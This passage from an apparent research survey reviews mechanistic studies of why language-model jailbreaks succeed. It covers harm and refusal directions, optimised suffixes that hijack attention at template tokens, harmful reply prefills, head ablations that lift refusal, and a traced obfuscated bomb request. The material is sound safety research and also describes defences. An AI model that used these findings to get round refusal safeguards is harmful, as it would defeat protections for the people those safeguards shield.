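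Treating harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. Pushing requests in this category away from its own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" every time, but pushing them away from the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. Models may therefore detect several kinds of harm separately and pass the results to a more general refusal signal, as Yeo and colleagues also found using sparse autoencoders.

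### Which attacks leave the harm signal in place

To study jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues collected prompts that had jailbroken each model and averaged each prompt's harm score over all layers at the last instruction token. They then counted how many prompts still had a positive score, meaning they were closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one.

| Successful prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
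|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Templates, such as personas | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Optimised suffixes nearly always left the harm score positive, and so did templates in the two Llama models. The refusal score was generally negative for both types of attack. These jailbreaks look like cases where the model detects harm but doesn't refuse. Persuasive rewriting often made the harm score negative, so in those cases the attack seems to have changed the model's judgement of harm.

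The suffix results are harder to interpret because the attacker adds the suffix to the end of the request, so the last instruction token is part of the suffix. A strange string of tokens might be closer to the harmful average just because it looks unlike an ordinary request. Adding similar suffixes to harmless requests would test this.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to accept harmful requests. Its harm scores for new harmful requests hardly changed, which fits the idea that the training affected only a later step. But activations at the last template token also still differed between harmful and harmless requests, even though the model now answered both, and steering the model along that difference still caused refusals. The last template token therefore doesn't simply record whether the model will refuse, and the split between the two positions is less clean than the clustering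 results suggest.

### A jailbreak that succeeds with an active refusal signal

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They tested three attack methods, one each for persona framing, rewriting and code obfuscation, which presents a request as a programming task. In layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers, the three methods had different effects:

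| | Harm signal active | Harm signal suppressed or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal active | Plain harmful requests | Rewriting |
| Refusal signal suppressed or absent | Persona framing | Code obfuscation, harmless requests |

Persona framing is consistent with the idea that a model can detect harm without refusing, while code obfuscation makes a harmful request look much like a harmless one. Both are compatible with the view that jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal, but rewriting the request is not, because the model answers even though that signal is active.

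This is also a problem for the simple view that the model detects harm and then refuses. Rewriting lowers the harm signal, so it is unclear what activates the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues had found that adding the refusal direction made Llama-3 refuse every harmless request, so the model should refuse a request that appears harmless but produces a strong refusal signal.

This result may arise because layer 27 is too late to show what controls the reply. In the related Llama-3 8B, Yin and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at layer 12. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar at about that layer. Alternatively, rewriting may leave the refusal signal above its level for harmless requests but too weak to cause a refusal. Yeo and colleagues measured a 40% drop in refusal features for successful rewriting in the same Llama model. This explanation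 could reconcile the two findings, since a signal can fall that much and still be clearly active.

The rewriting result is also uncertain for Qwen. Chua and colleagues write in one place that rewritten prompts had moderate to high scores for both harm and refusal, and in another that rewriting made the harm score negative in both models. Their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction also conflicts with their result for rewriting in Llama. The evidence for an exception to the suppression account therefore comes mainly from one attack method in one model, and from measurements without intervention.

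### Detecting harm while writing the reply

Chua and colleagues also looked for harm and refusal signals in the reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing replies, then used the differences as directions. During persona and rewriting jailbreaks, both signals rose to about the level seen with ordinary harmful prompts. Code obfuscation produced weaker signals, but the harm signal was still distinguishable from that of harmless replies. The researchers conclude that a model detects harm in its own reply even when it missed the harm in the prompt, though too late to change course. (How the opening words commit a model to a reply is a separate question.)

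The measurements may exaggerate this recovery. Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so a brief rise could look like a strong response. A strong refusal signal is also odd in replies that comply, so the direction may partly measure harmful subject matter.

The harm signal has a similar problem. Once a model has written several sentences of a harmful answer, its activations must contain information about what those sentences say, because the model needs it to continue. A direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones could be detecting only this information, so it does not show that the model classifies the reply as something it should not write.

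### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks work by separating the two signals, training a model to activate them together should make it harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues did this by adjusting a small set of added weights, equal to about 1% of the model. Let h be the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and r the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the last template token. Training minimises these penalties:

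penalty for a harmful prompt = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

penalty for a harmless prompt = max(0, h) + max(0, r)

Suppose a harmful prompt has h = 0.6 and r = −0.1, much like a persona jailbreak. The penalty is 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, and training reduces it by raising r. The same penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of replies. Training also includes examples of ordinary refusals and a penalty for changing replies to harmless prompts. The formula rewards each signal separately and doesn't directly make one depend on the other, although Chua and colleagues call the method coupling.

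The method reduced average attack success across four attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama (from 0.430 to 0.092) and 4.75 in Qwen (from 0.632 to 0.133). Attack success here measures how harmful the replies were, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

Part of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. The table shows the average score over three of the attacks and, in brackets, the share of harmless XSTest questions refused.

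| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 (10.9%) | 0.631 (9.1%) |
| Refusals only | 0.180 (23.9%) | 0.312 (33.9%) |
| Refusals, with a penalty for changing harmless replies | 0.233 (6.5%) | 0.400 (9.6%) |
| The same, with both signals trained | 0.120 (3.5%) | 0.173 (2.6%) |

Training the two signals roughly halved the score compared with the same method without them, and also reduced mistaken refusals. This is evidence that the signals are useful to train. It doesn't show that jailbreaks normally succeed by separating them, because strengthening either signal might protect a model no matter how the attack works.

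The results for code obfuscation fit the two-by-two table better. The score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that their training can only amplify a harm signal that already exists, but code obfuscation leaves almost none in the prompt. If that is right, training on the reply alone should work better against this attack than training on the prompt alone. It did in Llama (0.220 versus 0.270) but not in Qwen (0.330 versus 0.270).

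### Attention heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues studied the same question in individual attention heads. After tracing the refusal direction to the heads that supply it in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B, they measured each head's contribution for harmless requests, refused harmful requests, and successful jailbreaks of the same harmful requests. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. The findings therefore concern the rare attacks that work on models that usually resist them.

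The researchers classified heads by how much their scores overlapped for different kinds of prompt. If p and q are the distributions of a head's scores for two kinds, then:

overlap = ∫ min(p(s), q(s)) ds

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For example, suppose a score can only be high or low, and it is high for 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The two distributions share 0.2 at "high" and 0.2 at "low", so the overlap is 0.4.

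Yin and colleagues kept heads whose overlap between harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5. They classified a head as stable if its overlap between harmful requests and jailbreaks was above 0.5. They called the remaining heads "adversarially compromised" if attacks lowered their average score, and "safety-aligned" if attacks raised it.

| | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
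| Stable heads | 80 | 43 |
| Adversarially compromised heads | 21 | 20 |
| Safety-aligned heads | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, while most safety-aligned heads were in layers 5 to 12. This difference in position makes it less likely that attacks moved heads up or down at random, although random movement would also produce groups of similar size, as found at most cutoffs. The number of heads in each group depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama-3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 compromised and 8 safety-aligned heads, and a cutoff of 0.6 gives 45 and 51.

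The causal results for compromised heads are strong. Suppressing eight of them raised compliance with plain harmful requests from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Suppressing all of them raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for the same number of random heads. A stricter control would take the random heads from the same early layers as the compromised ones. The intervention also pushed the heads' output against the refusal signal, which may be a stronger effect than an attack has. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing these heads is enough to bypass refusal, not that every real attack works this way.

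The evidence that the other heads preserve information about harm is weaker. When the researchers suppressed safety-aligned heads during attacks, average activity in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. But the attacks had already reduced it by 44% and 28%. The measure also doesn't distinguish heads that promote refusal from heads that suppress it, so high activity doesn't necessarily mean a strong safety signal.

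Yin and colleagues then measured how much the original request and the text added by the attack each contributed to a head's score. The original request contributed about the same in compromised and safety-aligned heads. The added text lowered the typical score of compromised heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of safety-aligned heads by about as much. Safety-aligned heads may therefore respond more to the style of a jailbreak than to the harm in the request. Putting harmless requests in the same attack templates would help to test this.

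These results show that an attack can suppress some contributions to refusal while leaving others active. They are not direct evidence for a separate harm signal, because Yin and colleagues measured everything along the refusal direction.

### Whether the model "knows" that a request is harmful

A readable signal of harmfulness is not enough to show that a jailbroken model still knows, or believes, that a request is harmful, though researchers sometimes describe these results that way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful prompts mostly learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple methods that count short sequences of words did about as well, and the probes generalised poorly to new kinds of prompts.

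In a better-controlled test, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* varied harm and alarming words independently in prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 120 prompts for each combination. Removing the alarming words from harmful prompts left the refusal rate at 100% and the average score of a harm probe at 0.98. The words still had some effect on refusal, but less than harm did. A probe can therefore learn superficial cues from poorly matched prompts even if the model also represents harm itself.

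It is unclear how general that representation is. When Zhao and colleagues used their harm score to classify messages from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, it caught only about a third of the unsafe messages in Qwen2 and Llama-3. It caught 73% in Llama-2, but wrongly flagged most of the safe messages. In another dataset, adding a few examples of sexual content to the harmful average raised detection of such content in Qwen2 from 21.5% to 94.1%, which shows that the model's activations contained information the original score missed.

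Zhao and colleagues added a question about harm to requests, and found that changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer. This is better evidence than a probe, because it shows that the model uses the information to judge a request in that setting. But they ran this test on plain requests, and measured jailbreaks only by their scores. A jailbreak could leave information about harm at the last instruction token while preventing later layers from using it. It would then be misleading to say that the model knows the request is harmful, since the information would not affect the reply.

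A stronger test would keep the jailbreak in the prompt and ask the model whether the request could cause harm. If it answers "Certainly", and removing the harmfulness direction changes that answer, the model can still use information about harm during the attack. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses an adapted version of this question and scales the activations of individual attention heads to see whether the model's judgement changes. Applying that method to successful jailbreaks could show where the judgement stops influencing whether the model refuses.

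## The view that jailbreaks capture attention and the first words of the reply

A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This may happen because the information never reaches the position where the reply begins, or because the reply has already opened with agreement and a refusal no longer fits the text. Researchers who explain jailbreaks this way put more weight on timing and the flow of information than on any single direction in the model's activations. They expect the last template tokens and the first few words of the reply to mostly determine whether the model complies.

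### How far into a reply safety training reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes how a reply starts. They gave 330 harmful instructions to base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. The Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base models' replies with similar openings, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma, depending on the opening.

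Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions, and base models pick up this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model, at every position in a set of harmful answers:

difference = sum over all tokens v of P(v in chat model) × ln(P(v in chat model) / P(v in base model))

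Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives each 0.5, the difference is 0.37. If the models agree, it is zero. In both pairs of models, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Some decline would probably happen anyway, because twenty words of an answer narrow down what can come next, so any two good models will tend to agree.

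Qi and colleagues explain the pattern by how developers train models. People who write example replies almost never start a harmful answer and then refuse. In later training, developers reward or penalise replies that the model produces itself, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

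P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Training can bring this close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor then stays high, which matters whenever something else determines the first token.

Llama-2's chat model behaved roughly as this predicts. It normally refused all 330 requests, but when the reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Even a long harmful opening didn't always work, so some of the model's safety training must affect more than the first few words. Some commercial services let users write the start of a reply, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a test of 32 open models and eight commercial ones, still lists this feature as a risk.

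### Training models to recover

If shallow training is the problem, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching abruptly to a refusal. They also included harmless requests with the model's original replies to preserve its other behaviour.

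| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffixes, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffixes, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two rows are the least surprising, since the training examples closely resemble the attack. The results for suffixes and sampling settings are a better test of the account, because the model saw neither in this training. Part of the gain may come from the additional ordinary refusals. Suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so either the training did not go deep enough or suffixes do something besides changing the opening of the reply.

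In a related experiment, Qi and colleagues instead protected the opening of the reply from further training on harmful examples, which can undo a chat model's refusals. They found that such training changes the first few tokens most. When they penalised changes mainly at the first five tokens, attack success after the training was 4.6% in Llama-2, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The penalised model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the unpenalised one.

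Newer models show a similar pattern. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes the safeguards of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as concentrated in its first few output tokens. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixed a safety-trained model's next-token scores into those of a Llama-3.1-8B model during generation. Mixing for only the first three steps raised refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%, and going beyond six steps added only about 4 points on a combined test. But *ALIGNBEAM* detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which usually come at the start of a reply, so this measure favours early changes.

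Shallow safeguards do not seem inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Averaged over three models, its staged training method suppressed tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. Its models also resisted harmful openings better.

### Template tokens as a weak point

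In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that models rely too much on information gathered at the template tokens before the reply when classifying a request as safe or unsafe to answer. If so, an attack would need to disturb only a few positions. They also report that detaching the safety mechanisms from the template can make models less vulnerable.

Zhao and colleagues' results fit a weaker version of this hypothesis, since their models refused less often without the template tokens but still refused most harmful requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence from the middle of replies. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message partway through a harmful answer, probes could detect harm much more clearly at those tokens than at the words the model had just written. Chat models may learn to collect such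 information at template tokens because training requires them to choose there between answering and refusing.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined how optimised suffixes affect these positions. They optimised 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each against a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They call this percentage a suffix's universality.

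They then blocked attention to the suffix from different later positions in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking attention from other positions, such as the opening words of the reply, only occasionally stopped the attack.

The suffix acts through the template to do more than produce an agreeing opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeing first word themselves, the block still stopped nearly all attacks. When they supplied a whole agreeing phrase, it stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. This additional effect may explain why Qi and colleagues' deeper training reduced suffix attacks less than it reduced attacks that supply the opening.

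The main result is partly expected. A suffix can't change how the model processes the request before it, so if the template tokens can't attend to the suffix either, the model starts its reply almost as if the suffix were absent. The experiment also shows that the jailbreak still rarely worked even though the reply's own tokens could attend to the suffix.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Copying the first few reply tokens as well raised the success rate only slightly. For these suffixes, the template tokens are necessary in nearly all cases and sufficient in most.

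### Measuring how much a suffix takes over

To see what happens at the template, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at its last token by source. In each layer, that output is a vector y, the sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. If s is the part that comes from the suffix, then:

share of the suffix = (s · y) / (length of y)²

The shares of all sources add up to 1. For example, suppose y has two entries and equals (4, 3), the sum of (4, 2) from the suffix, (−1, 1) from the request and (1, 0) from everything else. The squared length of y is 25, so the suffix has a share of 22/25 = 0.88, the request −1/25 = −0.04, and the rest 4/25 = 0.16. The request's negative share means that it pushes slightly against the total.

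Optimised suffixes had, on average over the upper half of Gemma's layers, more than 1.5 times the share of any other kind of added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate. The request's share shrank accordingly. In one example, the request's share began to fall after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

Suffixes with larger shares also tended to be more universal, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so a large share isn't just a by-product of a successful attack. The correlation is moderate, however, and leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained.

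Part of the reason may be that the share measures how much a suffix contributes but not what it contributes, so two suffixes with the same share could push the model towards different replies. Arditi and colleagues had found that one suffix drew attention away from the request while the refusal signal fell, so a suffix could weaken that signal by taking over the template. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the directions involved for later work.

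They also used the finding to build a defence. They selected the 1% of contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens that had the highest attention weights, and shrank those contributions to a tenth of their size. The method can be applied without knowing which tokens belong to a suffix, or whether there is one.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original model | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
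| Attack success with the defence | 9.3% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| General-knowledge score, original model | 56.7% | 57.5% | 67.3% |
| General-knowledge score with the defence | 55.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% |

The paper describes this as a reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 10, but these figures give 2.5 to 6.4. The figures are still good causal evidence, because a small change to one route through the model stopped most of the attacks in all three models with little loss of ability. The suffixes had been optimised against the original models, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against suffixes designed to get round it.

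### One jailbreak traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Optimised suffixes take over the last positions before the reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied an obfuscated request that worked differently, in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's features lead to one output token on one prompt. To make one, they:

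1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features that a person can often interpret.
2. Run the prompt, keep the original model's attention weights, and add "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. Estimate how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output, discard the ones with little effect, and group the rest by meaning.
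4. Suppress or activate some of the features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous requests and then for refusal, which made the model begin with "I", as in "I do not provide". The obfuscated version hid the word "bomb" in a simple letter code. Claude wrote out the word, gave a sentence of general information on making a bomb, and only then refused to go into detail.

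The graph suggests that the model did not understand the hidden word before writing it. Separate features each promoted some of the letters, but the model never combined them into a representation of a bomb, so the refusal features had nothing to respond to until it wrote the word.

The model still didn't refuse after writing the word. Features for bombs were active, but those for making a bomb were not, apparently because attention had not connected the word with the request for instructions. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point, which could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features never raised the probability of a refusal above 6%.

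The missing features appeared when the model restated the task in its own words, and reached about 80% of their level for the direct request. By then the model was in the middle of a sentence, and the probability of an immediate refusal was about 5%. A few words later, about 30% of continuations still backed away from specifics, but after the first specific detail the model almost always finished the sentence or clause. It then began the next sentence with "However" and refused. This is an example of the harm signal that Chua and colleagues measured during replies, and it suggests that the signal can come too late partly because refusing in the middle of a sentence would be ungrammatical.

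The explanation for the delay is less certain than the one for the missed word. Lindsey and colleagues switched off features that mark the start of a sentence. With the attention weights held fixed, Claude mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When the attention weights could change, it kept complying. The features seem to matter, but largely through their effect on attention, which the graphs do not explain.

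Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal follow-up, describes a failed jailbreak that hid the same word differently. Claude refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, so the researchers changed the request to a harmless question about detecting one. Claude still refused, and its reply implied that the user had asked how to create a bomb. After starting with "I do not provide", Claude seems to have completed the sentence with something it would normally refuse. Sentence structure can therefore prolong a refusal as well as an answer. The graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal, because most of the input to the relevant features came from error nodes.

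Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are ones where the method worked. The bomb request shows that a jailbreak can succeed because a model assembles the meaning of a request too late, but it doesn't show how often this happens, even among obfuscated requests.

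### Refusal at the end of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models have many more tokens in which to recognise harm before they answer, but the move from reasoning to reply creates another point where a refusal can fail. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the activation h at a single token:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and then levelled off. In poorly protected models, including two small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning, just before the answer. Better-protected models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

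Yin, Leong and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse while they reason, and that something suppresses this intention at the end. The probe can't establish this, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary chat. It could partly be detecting a harmful subject, and the same is true of the signals that Chua and colleagues measured during replies. Training the probe on harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would separate refusal from subject matter.

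The interventions are better evidence of a failure at this point. The researchers measured how much each attention head's output at the closing tokens raised or lowered the probe's score. Removing the 3% of heads that lowered it most brought attack success below 10%. Before the removal, two of the weaker models had given harmful answers about 32% of the time on one test of plain harmful requests. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals, so the content of the reasoning seems to contribute to the failure.

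From about 40,000 safety training examples, Yin, Leong and colleagues also selected the 700 with the largest drop from the highest score during reasoning to the final score. Training on these reduced harmful answers on the same test from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Training on all the examples reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%. The other selection methods used at least 5,600 examples, so it's unclear whether 700 random ones would have done nearly as well.

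Reasoning does not have to make a model easier to jailbreak. The three safest open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* were all reasoning models: the two gpt-oss models and a version of Qwen3-Next. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) avoids a late decision by training models to refuse harmful requests before reasoning, and to reason only about requests they will answer.

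## Whether jailbreaks share one mechanism

The best evidence for each account of jailbreaks comes from a different type of attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied optimised suffixes, Lu and colleagues studied persona framing, and Lindsey and colleagues traced a single obfuscated request. Each account might hold only for the attacks it was based on, or they might all describe parts of one process that every successful jailbreak triggers. The answer matters to developers because a defence against a shared mechanism should also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

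### Using one attack's vector against another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, make the best-known case for a shared mechanism, which they first proposed in 2024. They tested 26 types of attack and 352 harmful requests on seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each attack type that worked well on a model, they computed a "jailbreak vector" by subtracting the model's mean activation on the plain requests from its mean activation on the same requests with the attack, both at the last instruction token. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different attacks had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, gave a vector much less like the others, so the similarity doesn't arise just because the prompt has changed.

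The researchers then reran successful jailbreaks of every type while subtracting one type's vector at a middle layer. They repeated this with random vectors of the same length, and with jailbreak vectors from which they had removed the harmfulness direction.

The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still worked. Without any change to the activations, the figure would be 100%.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Without harmfulness | Random vector |
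|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The averages include jailbreaks of the same type that the vector was computed from. This makes little difference in the first four models, where Ball and colleagues used 12 to 14 types, but the Llama results come from only two or three types and at most 50 prompts. Still, a vector computed from optimised suffixes, which look like gibberish, stopped every jailbreak in the three models where they tried it.

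The success of subtracting jailbreak vectors is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because in most of the models these vectors point partly away from harmfulness. Subtracting one therefore makes the request seem more harmful to the model, and a large enough increase could stop any jailbreak, however it works. Ball and colleagues confirmed that adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse harmless questions, but they didn't test whether subtracting the jailbreak vectors does the same in their main experiments. Subtracting them lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by up to 2.8 points in Vicuna and MPT, up to 5 in Llama and 16 in Qwen, the model where it also stopped almost every jailbreak.

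The vectors also may not isolate what makes an attack succeed. In Qwen, a poem-based attack worked on only 30% of requests, so most of the 282 prompt pairs used to compute its vector must have come from failed attacks. Subtracting that vector still stopped every jailbreak in the test. The vector must therefore capture some effect that the attack has on the activations even when the model refuses.

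### How much of the overlap is about harm

Removing the harmfulness component made the vectors much less effective at stopping jailbreaks in six of the seven models, but made almost no difference in the seventh, MPT. Even without that component, the vectors stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector did. Ball and colleagues conclude that making a request seem less harmful is a central part, but not all, of what attacks share.

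In most of the models tested, activations at the end of the instruction were less similar to the harmfulness direction for successful jailbreaks than for the plain requests. But the size of the drop did not correspond to how well an attack worked. In Qwen, one persona attack lowered the similarity comparatively little and still succeeded on 96% of requests.

These results can be consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that optimised suffixes and most persona templates left the harm score positive, because the two studies measured different things. Ball and colleagues measured whether the signal fell below its level for the plain request, while Zhao and colleagues measured whether it was still closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. A signal can fall far below its level for the plain request and still be closer to the harmful average.

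### Attacks that work on several models

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied each of 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored how harmful and useful each reply was.

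To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations, its "neighbours", and then calculated:

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one)

If two models each have 100 neighbour pairs and share 50 of them, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some pairs of dissimilar models showed strong transfer.

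Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The correlation can't separate these explanations well because all 20 models belong to the Llama, Qwen or Gemma families. Models from one developer probably had similar safety training as well as similar representations.

Transfer between models also doesn't imply similarity between attacks. Suppose two models are vulnerable to persona framing and, for an unrelated reason, to requests in code. Both attacks would transfer between the models despite having nothing in common internally. The study is evidence that similar models have similar weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many kinds of weakness there are.

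### Probes that fail on a new attack

The main evidence against a shared mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues' *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the attack would succeed. On new prompts from the same methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

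Kirch and colleagues next took the ten most successful jailbreak methods, left one out of the training data at a time, and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and on some methods the probes did worse than guessing. Small neural networks also struggled with unseen methods, as linear probes did. Accuracy on these methods was consistently higher for a Mistral model without explicit safety training. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

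The probes could also have failed because they learned a shortcut. Some methods succeed far more often than others (in Llama-3.1 8B, the typical method worked on 4% of requests and the best on 40%), so a probe can predict success fairly well by recognising the method, without detecting whatever makes an attack work. That wouldn't help with an unfamiliar method, even if all attacks had the same effect on refusal. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method would remove the shortcut. Kirch and colleagues don't rule out universal features that their probes missed.

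They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. At a middle layer, they adjusted the activations until a probe predicted success or failure, then counted how often the model answered 100 harmful requests that contained no attack. Adjustments guided by a small neural network could raise or lower compliance, and had larger effects than those guided by a linear probe. So the probes had detected something that influences compliance, even though it did not generalise across attacks. But because the requests contained no attacks, the experiment doesn't show whether an intervention learned from some attacks would stop others.

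### Two attention heads under seven attacks

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for a common pattern in models' overall activations and in single components. They studied successful jailbreaks from seven methods in five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

In roughly the first ten layers, probes for harmful requests classified most of the jailbreaks as harmless. The researchers take this to mean that the attacks all deceive the model about harm. But in Llama-2 7B, the probes did not approach 99% accuracy until about layer 10, so the attacks look most alike where the probes are least reliable. In later layers, the probes still classified code obfuscation and layered fictional scenarios as harmless, but they classified some other attacks as harmful, including requests that a second model had rewritten. The patterns were similar in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter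 models.

For single components, the researchers measured how far each attention head's output favoured a refusing word over an agreeing one. In Llama-2 7B the words were "Sorry" and "Sure":

refusal score of a head = its contribution to the logit of "Sorry" − its contribution to the logit of "Sure"

One head contributed most to refusing, and another contributed most to agreeing. In the table, a score of 1 means the refusal head is as active as it usually is for harmful requests, or the agreement head is as active as it usually is for harmless ones.

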